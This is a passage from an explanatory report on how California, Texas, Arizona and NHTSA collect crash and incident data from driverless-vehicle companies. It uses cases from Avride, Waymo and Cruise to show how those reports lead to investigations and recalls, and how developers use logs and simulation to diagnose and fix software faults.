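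Companies must report hard braking if the ADS slows the car by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. That rate is roughly half of what a car can manage on a dry road. They must also report what triggered the braking, and one option is "no recognized object". These reports could reveal needless braking early. But the rule covers only test vehicles on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, so it excludes all deployed robotaxis and most streets in San Francisco.

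### Notices for traffic violations

Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless vehicle break a traffic law can issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance to the company. (This date is from the regulations. The Assembly's paper gives 1 January.) The notice records the alleged violation, the time and place, the licence plate, and confirmation that the automated system was engaged.

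The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marked it for priority review because the driving seemed dangerous. The regulations set no fine for a notice. But the DMV can demand video and sensor data about the incident, and it may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a company that forwards a notice late, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance* (2026).

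The notices cover some of what the federal order leaves out, but they cannot be used to calculate a rate of violations, because an officer has to witness each violation.

### Trip and incident data for the CPUC

In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles before the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) will let it carry passengers. The CPUC has a pilot programme for free rides and a deployment programme for paid ones. Its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) requires companies in the deployment programme to file quarterly data with a row for every trip and every request that no car fulfilled. Each row gives the time, location, miles and vehicle. Companies in the pilot programme must file the same data once they exceed 300 passenger trips in a quarter.

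Before this decision, companies reported incidents to the commission as quarterly totals, which could not show whether incidents clustered at certain times. Companies must now list each collision, citation, complaint, and claim of harassment or assault separately, with its time, coordinates, and any payouts. For a collision, they must also identify any report they made to NHTSA, so an analyst can match the two records. The decision also added a requirement to report stoppages, in which a vehicle stands still when it should be moving.

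The commission also announced that operators must report any collision to it and NHTSA simultaneously, within one day (CPUC, 2024). It adopted this rule before NHTSA stopped requiring one-day reports, so a company should ask the commission's staff whether the deadline still applies, and meet it until they say otherwise.

Companies can redact their quarterly filings while the commission reviews their claims of confidentiality. Platform Aeronaut, a website that tracks the filings, warns that whole tables of numbers may be missing. Waymo stopped publicly disclosing its local trip numbers in 2025, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*.

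### A $400 scrape in San Francisco

Suppose a deployed robotaxi scrapes a parked car on a San Francisco street on Tuesday 17 November 2026, causing $400 of damage and no injuries. The company learns of the crash from its logs the same day.

| Recipient | Report | Due |
|---|---|---|
| CPUC | Collision report | Wednesday 18 November, under the 2024 rule |
| NHTSA | Monthly report, because the robotaxi struck another vehicle | Tuesday 15 December |
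| California DMV | The same report, as a spreadsheet file | Tuesday 15 December |
| CPUC | An entry in the incident data | With the filing for October to December |

Drivers in California must also report a crash to the DMV within ten days if it injures or kills someone or does more than $1,000 of damage to any one person's property, according to the California Legislature's 2017 bill summary *Autonomous vehicles*. The state's hit-and-run law requires a driver who damages an unattended car to notify its owner and the police, which a company operating a driverless car has to arrange remotely.

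Small changes to the facts change which reports the company must file. If the robotaxi stops in a traffic lane after the scrape and an employee has to collect it, the company must include the stop in the immobilisation report due on 31 December. If another car scrapes the stationary robotaxi instead, causing the same $400 of damage, the company reports the collision to the CPUC, whose rule covers any collision, but not to NHTSA or the DMV.

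### California's action against Cruise

The DMV has taken formal action against only two developers, Pony.ai and Cruise. Under the 2018 regulations it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which made it reluctant to act on lesser problems. In August 2023, days after the CPUC allowed Cruise to run a paid service around the clock, Cruise cars blocked emergency responders, froze at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV did not want to shut the company down, so it negotiated a voluntary 50 percent cut in Cruise's fleet.

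A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian on 2 October, and the DMV withdrew the company's driverless permits within the month. The DMV alleged that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by stopping the video before the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to run cars without a driver. Shepardson reported for Reuters that Cruise also agreed to pay the CPUC $112,500, the maximum penalty, for failing to provide complete information promptly.

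That penalty was less than a tenth of the $1.5 million that Cruise later paid NHTSA. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, because it ended the company's driverless service in its home city almost a year before the federal settlement. A state that issues permits can respond to a misleading account much faster than an agency that has to build a penalty case.

The 2026 regulations give the DMV milder options. It can now limit a company's fleet, area or hours, or require a driver on board. The DMV can immediately restrict or suspend a deployment permit if a company misrepresents safety information or its vehicles pose an imminent hazard.

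### Driverless trucks, and states that ask for less

California barred automated vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more until April 2026. Truck developers can now apply for permits, but they must complete 500,000 test miles with a driver and another 500,000 without one before deployment. Up to 400,000 miles at each stage may come from other states if the developer gives California its collision reports, hard-braking events, system failures and mileage from that testing. A company that wants to count its Texas miles must therefore have kept records that Texas law did not require it to file.

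Texas tightened its rules in 2025 with Senate Bill 2807, which requires a company to get authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles before it carries passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. The requirement covers trucks and took effect in May 2026. The company must state that its vehicles can obey traffic law, have a recording device and can reach a safe stop if the ADS fails. It must also give the state a plan for first responders. The department can withdraw the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. The statute requires no routine reports of crashes, miles or stalled vehicles.

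Arizona requires even less. Under a 2021 law, a company must send the state a written statement about its vehicles' abilities and a plan for interacting with police. The law also covers commercial trucks and does not require regular safety data. If the $400 scrape had happened in Phoenix or Austin, the monthly report to NHTSA would have been the only one about the automated system.

Officials in Arizona and Texas therefore depend heavily on the federal order. Since 2021, companies have reported 1,352 crashes in California to NHTSA, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, according to the California State Assembly. If the order expires in April 2028 without a replacement, Arizona and Texas will have to rely on police reports and whatever companies volunteer. California will continue to receive crash reports unless Congress overrides its rules.

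## How NHTSA uses the reports to open investigations

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation screens crash reports filed under the Standing General Order, along with owners' complaints, early warning reports and press coverage. In reports from one developer, Avride, the agency found a series of crashes in Dallas and Austin. These crashes led to a federal investigation and a recall in 2026, even though Texas does not require routine crash reports from companies that operate automated vehicles.

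### From a report to a recall

A crash report gives the company's account of one event, which is rarely enough to establish a defect. NHTSA staff look for crashes that need closer review and for similar crashes that may share a cause, then ask the company for video and logs. For a few crashes, NHTSA sends special crash investigators, who examine the vehicle and the scene and reconstruct the crash in detail.

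If the evidence points to a possible defect, NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of an investigation. The table shows the full process.

| Step | What NHTSA needs to find out | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Whether a crash, or a group of similar crashes, needs follow-up | Crash reports, complaints, early warning reports, press coverage |
| Follow-up questions | What the vehicle did | Video and logs from the company |
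| Special crash investigation | How one serious crash happened | Inspection of the vehicle and scene, recorder data |
| Preliminary evaluation | Whether there may be a defect, and how many similar incidents exist | The company's formal answers on incidents, software versions and design changes |
| Engineering analysis | How widespread and severe the problem is | Further technical analysis and a wider set of incidents |
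| Recall | What the defect is, which vehicles have it and how to repair it | The company's recall report |
| Recall query | Whether the repair worked | Incidents after the repair |

NHTSA has no fixed number of incidents that triggers a preliminary evaluation. In November 2026, it opened one into a child car seat after five reports of a broken clip. The same day, it opened an engineering analysis of a Honda engine feature that drew on 701 complaints.

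NHTSA opened an investigation after a single crash in January 2026, when a Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica struck a nine-year-old girl who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. Waymo told the agency the same day and filed its formal report five days later. The investigation opened the day Waymo filed that report, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). For a crash like this, the report mainly documents the facts, because the agency already knows about the crash.

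In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system, because of four reported crashes in poor visibility. The agency wanted to learn whether the system could detect and respond to such conditions, whether similar crashes had occurred, and what Tesla had changed in the software. It later upgraded the case to an engineering analysis.

During a formal investigation, NHTSA sends the company an information request, a letter of numbered questions. A company that does not answer promptly and fully faces the same maximum penalties as one that fails to file a crash report.

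An investigation can end in an upgrade, a recall or no further action, and NHTSA sometimes closes one investigation in favour of another. Closing an investigation without a recall does not show that the product has no defects. If NHTSA finds a defect and the company will not act, the agency can order a recall, but companies usually file one first.

### Avride: 16 crashes in Texas

Avride develops driving software and runs it on cars it owns. It has carried passengers in Dallas through Uber's app since December 2025. NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride on 6 May 2026. In *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), the agency cited 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin among a fleet of about 200 vehicles. One crash allegedly caused a minor injury, and the rest only damaged property.

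All 16 crashes were reported under the Standing General Order. The opening document lists no owners' complaints or early warning reports, as one would expect for a company that has sold no cars. It lists 18 report versions for the 16 crashes because Avride submitted one report three times.

Individually, the reports could look trivial. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces one from February 2026. An Avride car had stopped in the right-hand lane of a Dallas street to pick up a passenger. As it began to move forward, it and an SUV driving in the next lane collided. The reported speed was 3 mph and nobody was hurt.

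NHTSA reviewed video of every crash and found problems with three driving behaviours:

- changing lanes, where the cars moved into the path of vehicles beside them or straight into them;
- responding to other vehicles in the lane ahead or entering it, where the cars failed to slow or stop;
- responding to stationary objects that partly blocked the lane, where the cars hit them.

The agency wrote that the crashes might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence", and that some of the driving might also have violated traffic laws. A human operator who was supposed to prevent such crashes sat in the driver's seat in all 16 cases, so the investigation had to examine the safeguards as well as the software.

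#### The company's reply about its mileage

Avride responded that its incidents had steadily declined relative to the miles it drove, according to The Machine Record, an online register of incidents. The claim is plausible because the company had been updating its software throughout the winter. But neither the order nor Texas requires companies to report mileage, so nobody outside Avride and NHTSA can check the claim from public records.

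Even if the reply were confirmed, it would not settle whether the cars have a defect. A company can reduce its overall crash rate while its cars still change lanes dangerously, and in a defect investigation NHTSA assesses whether that particular behaviour poses an unreasonable risk.

#### The recall

NHTSA sent Avride an information request on 26 June, seven weeks after opening the case, and the company answered on 7 August. Avride's safety board decided on 13 August to report a defect, and the company filed a recall covering 223 vehicles on 19 August. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) contains the company's account.

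Avride described a fault that could make its software steer a car into the next lane, or swerve in response to a developing conflict, without yielding to a vehicle already there or leaving a safe margin. This could happen with little warning, leaving the operator little time to take over, which helps explain why cars kept crashing even with an operator supervising.

The remedy was three software updates released between January and March 2026. They restricted the car's sideways movements and stopped it from starting a lane change when the software identified a potential conflict. Every vehicle had them by 27 April, nine days before NHTSA opened the investigation. A fourth update, which warns the operator of an impending collision, had reached 60 percent of the fleet by 8 August, and Avride aimed to finish installing it by the end of that month.

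The investigation led Avride to review the fault it had already repaired, though the investigation had not prompted the main repair. The company reassessed the crashes alongside its disengagement data and near-miss records, which it had no federal duty to report, and concluded that the fault had been serious enough to require a recall. The recall put the fault on the public record and requires Avride to send NHTSA eight quarterly progress reports, followed by three annual reports.

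Some points remain unresolved:

- The recall covers only sideways movement. It does not address the cars' failure to slow for vehicles ahead or their collisions with stationary objects. In early December 2026, The Machine Record listed no further step in the case.
- Avride wrote that NHTSA had cited 21 incidents, but the agency's opening document counts 16 crashes. Neither document explains the difference.
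- NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall describes the affected software as versions before the first January update. Avride's filing includes everything before the July release. The filing is the better guide, because by Avride's own account the repair was not complete until the March update.

### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi with no human operator on board approached a school bus in Atlanta from a side street on the bus's right. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, passing close to children getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side.

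A Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus but hit nothing, so Waymo did not have to report the incident under the order. NHTSA learned of it from the media and opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency had only this one incident, in which no one was injured, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

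Austin's school district wrote to Waymo that its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times, and asked the company to stop operating while children were being picked up and dropped off. On 24 November, Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply, whether it had a software fix, and whether it would file a recall for it. Waymo declined to suspend service, saying its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

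#### The data NHTSA demanded

NHTSA followed up on 3 December with NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which asked for far more than a crash report contains:

- the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus;
- every related complaint, claim and citation from the previous three years;
- the software version, location and time of each incident, and the time of any request for remote assistance;
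- video from at least 30 seconds before each potential violation until at least 30 seconds after it, including video of any remote assistance;
- a rendering of each incident that showed the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users, synchronised with the video;
- every relevant design change since March 2020.

Investigators can use the number of encounters to turn a count of violations into a rate. The video and rendering also let them tell whether the car failed to recognise the bus or recognised it but drove on. The questions covered each stage of loading and unloading, so Waymo could not limit its answers to the situation in the Atlanta video.

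#### What the recall changed

Waymo filed its recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explained that it had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and move off to clear the path.

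The update made the cars prioritize staying stopped over getting out of the way. Waymo installed it on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, before filing the recall. The company knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

Waymo's filing also shows that the company knew about the problem before NHTSA did. Its monitoring had detected an event on 22 September, the date of the Atlanta incident, and in October its engineers were analysing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed buses. The order did not give NHTSA access to the monitoring or the analysis.

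#### The failures after the repair

CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reported another violation on 1 December, two weeks after the update was complete. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the Austin district had counted 24 by mid-January, even though Waymo had tested its software on the district's buses in December.

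At least one of these incidents had a cause that the recall did not address. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus picking up children. Its software then queried a remote assistant on whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. These are preliminary findings from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The software had apparently been uncertain and requested help, so changing the car's priorities could not have prevented the error.

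On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency closed the original evaluation and replaced it with the query, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

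NHTSA's main reason was that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. This shows that the problem persisted, but not that the update had no effect. The faulty release had been in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair, while the period since then included roughly 40 weeks of school. Even if the update had cut weekly violations by three quarters, the later period would still contain more of them. NHTSA asked for the number of encounters with buses, which would show whether the update reduced the rate of violations, but it has published neither that figure nor the total number of incidents.

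*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026. Violations may have become less frequent, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car is cited only if somebody sees or films the violation and the authorities act on it.

### Emergency responders

NHTSA took a different approach to robotaxis that obstruct police, firefighters and ambulances. In July 2026 its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the whole industry. Claims Journal reported that automated vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", and NHTSA said it would meet developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

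Writing to all the companies was quicker than opening a separate investigation of each one, and it suited a problem that several developers may share. It also had less force. According to *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026), NHTSA named no companies or incidents and specified no penalties. Without published incidents, outsiders cannot tell which companies had the problem or whether they have fixed it.

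On 30 November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over a related fault. The vehicles had entered closed freeway lanes and had not stayed stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). According to Waymo's report to NHTSA (2026), the company had already restricted freeway driving earlier in the year because of how its cars behaved around construction zones, then recalled the software in June and resumed freeway service later that month.

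### Are crash reports a good trigger?

NHTSA calls the order's reports "a primary source of information" about potential defects in automated driving and Level 2 systems. The Avride case supports this. Robotaxi fleets have no private owners who could file complaints, and passengers may not know why a car hit something. Without the order, NHTSA might have heard of one or two of the 16 crashes from the local press, and probably would not have seen the pattern. Reports of minor crashes were essential to seeing it, since a rule limited to crashes with injuries would have revealed only one.

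Critics argue that a system triggered by crashes misses failures that have not yet caused one. The school bus case strongly supports this view. Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped buses without hitting anyone, and the crash reports would have revealed the problem only once a car had hit a child or another vehicle. Other recalls also concern dangerous behaviour rather than a particular kind of crash. In May 2026, for example, Waymo recalled software that might slow for a flooded lane on a fast road but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

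Faults differ in how often they lead to a collision. Careless lane changes cause many small collisions, so they show up early in crash reports. Passing a stopped school bus rarely causes a collision, but when it does, the victim may be a child. Counting violations gives a much earlier warning of such faults than counting crashes.

NHTSA's other sources can fill some of the gap, but they depend on witnesses or cameras. Atlanta's case began with a media report, and Austin's school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arm. Anyone can also petition NHTSA to investigate. In October 2026 the agency opened a review to decide whether to grant a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in school zones, which included three links to videos (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)). A fault that nobody films can go unnoticed by the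 agency for much longer.

The companies have better information than NHTSA. Waymo's monitoring detected the rise in bus violations, and Avride used near-miss records to assess its lane-change fault. NHTSA needs a reason to open an investigation, but once it opens one, it can demand such data without requiring every other company to report it.

Requiring all companies to report near misses would give NHTSA a reason to investigate, but companies would have to judge which events count, as they do for California's disengagement reports. A short list of specific events, such as passing a school bus with its stop arm out, would leave much less to judgement. The reports would still miss violations that a company did not detect, such as a car passing a school bus it did not recognise.

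## How developers use recorded data to find a fault and change the software

Engineers need far more information to repair a fault in an ADS than a crash report contains, so they work from the vehicle's logs, which record what the sensors detected, how the software interpreted it and what the car then did. Companies use different tools but work in broadly the same order. Engineers save the logs, find the part of the software that went wrong, change it, test the change and check whether the fault returns.

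### Saving the record

An ADS vehicle produces too much sensor data to keep all of it. A typical design stores the most recent data in a buffer that the computer keeps overwriting, much as an EDR does with speed and braking. When a trigger fires, the computer copies the buffer to permanent storage. Triggers can include an impact, hard braking, a request for remote assistance or a passenger's call for help. A badly wrong prediction can also be a trigger, such as when the software predicted that a van would go straight but it turned left. Recording such errors may reveal a fault before it causes a crash.

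The car can send a short summary over the mobile network immediately and upload the full log at the depot. The log is of little use without the software and map versions that the car was running. Engineers should keep the original log untouched and work on copies, because investigators may ask for the original.

Triggers can miss light contacts. If a 2,000-kilogram robotaxi nudges an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 2 mph, the car's speed changes by less than 0.1 mph. Over a tenth of a second, that is a deceleration of about 0.3 metres per second squared, less than gentle braking produces. A developer can add microphones or pressure sensors, or make the software raise an alarm whenever its outlines of the car and another object overlap. The overlap alarm won't work if the software failed to detect the pedestrian, which may be the reason the car hit them.

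If no trigger fires and a pedestrian complains three days later, the car will have overwritten the buffer long before then. California's 30-second recording rule covers even a light collision, but a recorder cannot save data from a collision the car did not detect. To reduce this risk, the developer can keep a much smaller log of speed, position and detected objects for weeks and give staff a way to freeze a vehicle's storage as soon as a complaint arrives.

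### Putting the records on one clock

Most driving software works in stages, and a fault can begin at any of them.

| Record | Example of a fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Sensors | Low sun blinded a camera |
| Perception | The software took a pedestrian for a post |
| Prediction | It expected the pedestrian to wait at the kerb |
| Planning | It predicted correctly but chose a path with too little room |
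| Control | It chose a safe path, but the car braked later than planned |

The stages run on different computers at different speeds, so engineers first have to align the records in time. During one sweep of a lidar that turns ten times a second, a car at 30 mph moves 1.3 metres. Each entry therefore needs two timestamps, one for when the sensor took the measurement and one for when the software finished processing it. Without the measurement time, a slow perception stage can look like a planner that reacted late, leading engineers to repair the wrong part. NHTSA asked Waymo for aligned records of this kind in the school bus case.

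### Replaying the scene

In log replay, engineers feed the recorded sensor data back into the software. They first run the version that was on the car to check that it repeats the mistake. If it doesn't, the replay is missing something, perhaps a delay that occurred only on the road.

Developers can then replay the same data through a new version of the software, but only up to the point where it would drive differently. If the new version would have braked earlier, the car would have been further back than where the images were recorded. To go beyond that point, they need a simulator that reconstructs the scene and generates what the sensors would have detected from the new position.

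Simulation also lets developers change one condition and keep the rest the same, a method called counterfactual simulation. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) describes a version for crashes. The researchers establish a baseline, move the vehicles along set paths to the chosen moment, then run the scene forward under the changed condition. They grade the result by the shortest time to collision, where zero is a crash and more than 2 seconds counts as risk-free.

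The same method can locate the fault. Engineers replace the output of one stage with the right answer, for example by labelling the pedestrian correctly, and run the scene again. If the car now stops, the error is probably in perception. If it still doesn't, they keep the corrected label and do the same for prediction. This is harder when a single neural network does most of the driving, because there may be no separate outputs to replace. Engineers can still alter the scene, for instance by removing the glare, and see whether the car behaves differently.

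### What half a second is worth

A car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres a second) needs 15.0 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. If its software detects a stationary obstacle half a second earlier, the car starts braking 6.7 metres farther from it.

The impact speed v follows from v² = u² − 2ad, where u is the speed when braking begins, a is the deceleration and d is the distance the car covers while braking.

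| Distance braked before the real impact | Impact speed | Impact speed if detected 0.5 seconds earlier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 mph | 22 mph |
| 3 metres | 27 mph | 18 mph |
| 6 metres | 23 mph | 12 mph |
| 9 metres | 19 mph | None: the car stops 0.7 metres short |

Braking half a second earlier reduces the impact speed by 8 mph in the first row and prevents the crash in the last, because a braking car loses more speed with each metre as it slows. An error of a few metres in the log can therefore change the conclusion from "less severe" to "avoidable".

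The calculation also assumes that:

- the delay between detection and braking is the same in both cases;
- the brakes reach full force at once, although real brakes take a moment to build up;
- the software would have braked just as firmly at the earlier moment, when it may have been less sure of what it was detecting;
- the obstacle stays where it was.

The last assumption fails whenever the obstacle is a person. In the 6-metre row, earlier braking delays the car's arrival at the point of impact by 0.36 seconds. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about half a metre in that time, which might be enough to clear the bumper. But the pedestrian might also see the car slowing and stop in front of it.

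### How other road users would have reacted

The simplest way to simulate other road users is to have them move exactly as they did in the recording. But if the robotaxi brakes earlier in the simulation than it really did, the car behind cannot respond and may hit it.

*AETHER* (2026) measured the effect by running four driving programs through the same scenes twice, once with replayed traffic and once with traffic that reacted. Across 656 pairs of runs, reactive traffic cut the collisions that were not the automated car's fault by 0.28 per run. Replay produced 200 such collisions with vehicles, 98 percent of them rear-end crashes. The automated car had braked harder than 4 m/s² in the preceding two seconds in only 6 percent of cases, so sudden braking does not explain them. Collisions that were the car's fault rose by 0.04 per run, too little to distinguish from no change.

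A developer could therefore ignore collisions that the automated car did not cause. That would remove most of the false collisions, but it would also hide real rear-end crashes that result from needless braking.

Simulated drivers who react too well create the opposite problem. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) used a standard formula for how one car follows another. With its default settings, the formula keeps such large gaps that the follower never hit the lead car when it braked as scripted. The researchers had to vary the followers from timid to aggressive to get realistic results. If a developer tested harder braking against the default followers, the change would appear to cause no rear-end crashes.

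Models that learn from recorded traffic partly solve this problem. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) found that they produced far fewer collisions than replay when the automated car departed from the log. However, some models that closely reproduced the recorded drivers did much worse once the automated car did something new, because they had learned what drivers did in the recording rather than how drivers respond.

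Nobody knows how a particular driver would have reacted, so a careful study reports results for a range of reactions. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) simulated a remotely driven car losing its connection while another car follows it. The study ran about 186,000 starting scenes with assumed reaction times in half-second steps up to 2.5 seconds. It cites one source that uses 2 seconds for the "overwhelming majority" of drivers and another that uses 2.5. At 30 mph, a car travels 6.7 metres in that extra half second, as much as the earlier detection gained in the example above.

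A developer can also use a published model of human behaviour, which outsiders can at least inspect. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) provides a model of how drivers avoid collisions, and its code. A company that claims a crash was unavoidable, or that an update would have prevented it, should name the model of other road users it relied on.

### Testing the fix

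A fix has to work in the scene that prompted it, which is the easiest test to pass. Engineers also run the new version on an archive of past scenes to find where it drives worse than the old one. For example, a change that makes the car more cautious near cones may also make it stop for a single cone left on the pavement. Software releases can introduce faults, as one did with Waymo's school bus fault.

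Recorded scenes cannot cover every situation, so developers also invent new ones, often by varying a real event's speeds, angles or lighting. Invented crashes are only useful if the people in them behave plausibly. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) checks whether its simulated drivers go through the same stages as drivers in real crashes, from forming an intention, through becoming aware of the risk, to making an emergency response. It also compares the two groups' reaction times and how hard they brake.

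The developer then has to decide whether the new version is safe enough to release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out Waymo's guidelines for approving a deployment. In its summary, Waymo (2025) lists twelve criteria for judging whether the remaining risk is acceptably low and acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to decide this.

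*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sorts dangerous behaviour by how severe the outcome could be and by the vehicle's role in the conflict. This helps developers avoid judging an update only by the number of collisions. An update that prevents 50 parking scrapes and adds one high-speed crash reduces that number but may well be worse.

*Waymo Safety Methodology*, a set of unofficial notes, describes a program called the Critic that uses Waymo's simulator to check improvements before release. Automatic grading makes it practical to test many scenes, but the grader can make the same mistakes as the driving software. If both misread a row of cones, for example, the simulator will report a success.

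### Releasing it in stages

Developers can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few vehicles first, perhaps with safety operators aboard, and then on the rest of the fleet. If the early vehicles do worse, the developer stops the release or restores the old version.

Releasing an update in stages catches common faults but often misses rare ones. Suppose a new version has a fault that appears once in a million miles, in a fleet that drives two million miles a week. If 5 percent of the cars get the update first, they drive 100,000 miles in a week and have about a 10 percent chance of encountering the fault. Once the whole fleet has the update, the fault will appear about twice a week. Monitoring after the full release is therefore as much a part of testing as simulation is.

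Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place. A developer's fastest response is often to stop its cars from driving there or under the same conditions, which it can do before anyone knows the cause. Waymo responded this way to its construction-zone fault in 2026, but it had no such restriction in place when two of its cars hit the same pickup in 2023.

### The towed pickup truck

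On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, partly in the next lane. A Waymo car in that lane approached from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

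The fault was in how the software predicted the pickup's path. The pickup did not follow behind the tow truck as a towed vehicle normally does, and the software got its path wrong. A second collision within minutes was strong evidence that the first was not a fluke, even though the towing configuration was very rare.

Waymo wrote in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) that it told the Phoenix police about the collisions on the day they happened and NHTSA on 15 December 2023. It began installing the fix on 20 December and finished on 12 January 2024. A month later, it filed the recall, which covered 444 vehicles.

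### The construction zones

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of a fault that took longer to fix. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone in Phoenix. Five more entered such zones on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars and procedures handled closures.

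On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a freeway lane and kept going in an active construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It attributed the behaviour to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

The two explanations require different repairs, and Waymo made both. The update improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them more priority over other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one, which limits the harm if the first two changes fail. Waymo also enabled remote assistants to give more help to cars that had already entered a zone.

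| | Towed pickup | Construction zones |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 2 collisions on one day | 13 entries on three days, and other events |
| Vehicles | 444 | 3,871 |
| First event to start of the update | 9 days | 66 days |
| First event to end of the update | 32 days | 79 days |
| First event to recall decision | 58 days | 58 days |

Waymo had installed the update on every driverless vehicle by 29 June, four days after it began to resume freeway service. But it recorded eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, then three on 9 November, as Rivers reported. The last three happened even though Waymo had installed another software update on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

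Between April and November, Waymo changed its software or procedures three times, and each time its cars later entered closed lanes again. The autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The rate of lane-closure incidents may have fallen, since the fleet was growing, but the June filing does not give the number of closures that the cars handled correctly.

On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in all its markets. On 19 November it filed a new recall for 4,488 vehicles that also covers its sixth-generation system. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed.

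### When an update is a recall

Developers often change their software, and most changes are not recalls. Under the Safety Act, a manufacturer must notify NHTSA when it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect relates to safety. NHTSA's rules require the notice within five working days of that decision.

A software update counts as a recall if the old software posed an unreasonable safety risk, regardless of the size of the change. A few lines of code that keep cars from passing stopped school buses can be a recall, while a large update that makes the ride smoother is not. The law sets no number of crashes or miles that makes a risk unreasonable.

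The threshold for a recall can be low in practice, as the towed-pickup case shows. Waymo considered the collisions minor and the situation exceptionally rare, and it had already repaired every car, but it still filed a recall after discussing the matter with NHTSA five times. The company called the recall voluntary, but its safety board decided on it the day of the last discussion.

A recall can come after the repair or before it:

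- **After.** Waymo replaced software that had led to collisions with gates and chains on 7 November 2024, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, and filed the recall the following May. In November 2026 it recalled software that responded wrongly to hand signals at intersections, 13 days after completing the update. A car had followed an officer's directions and then crashed after something temporarily blocked the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).
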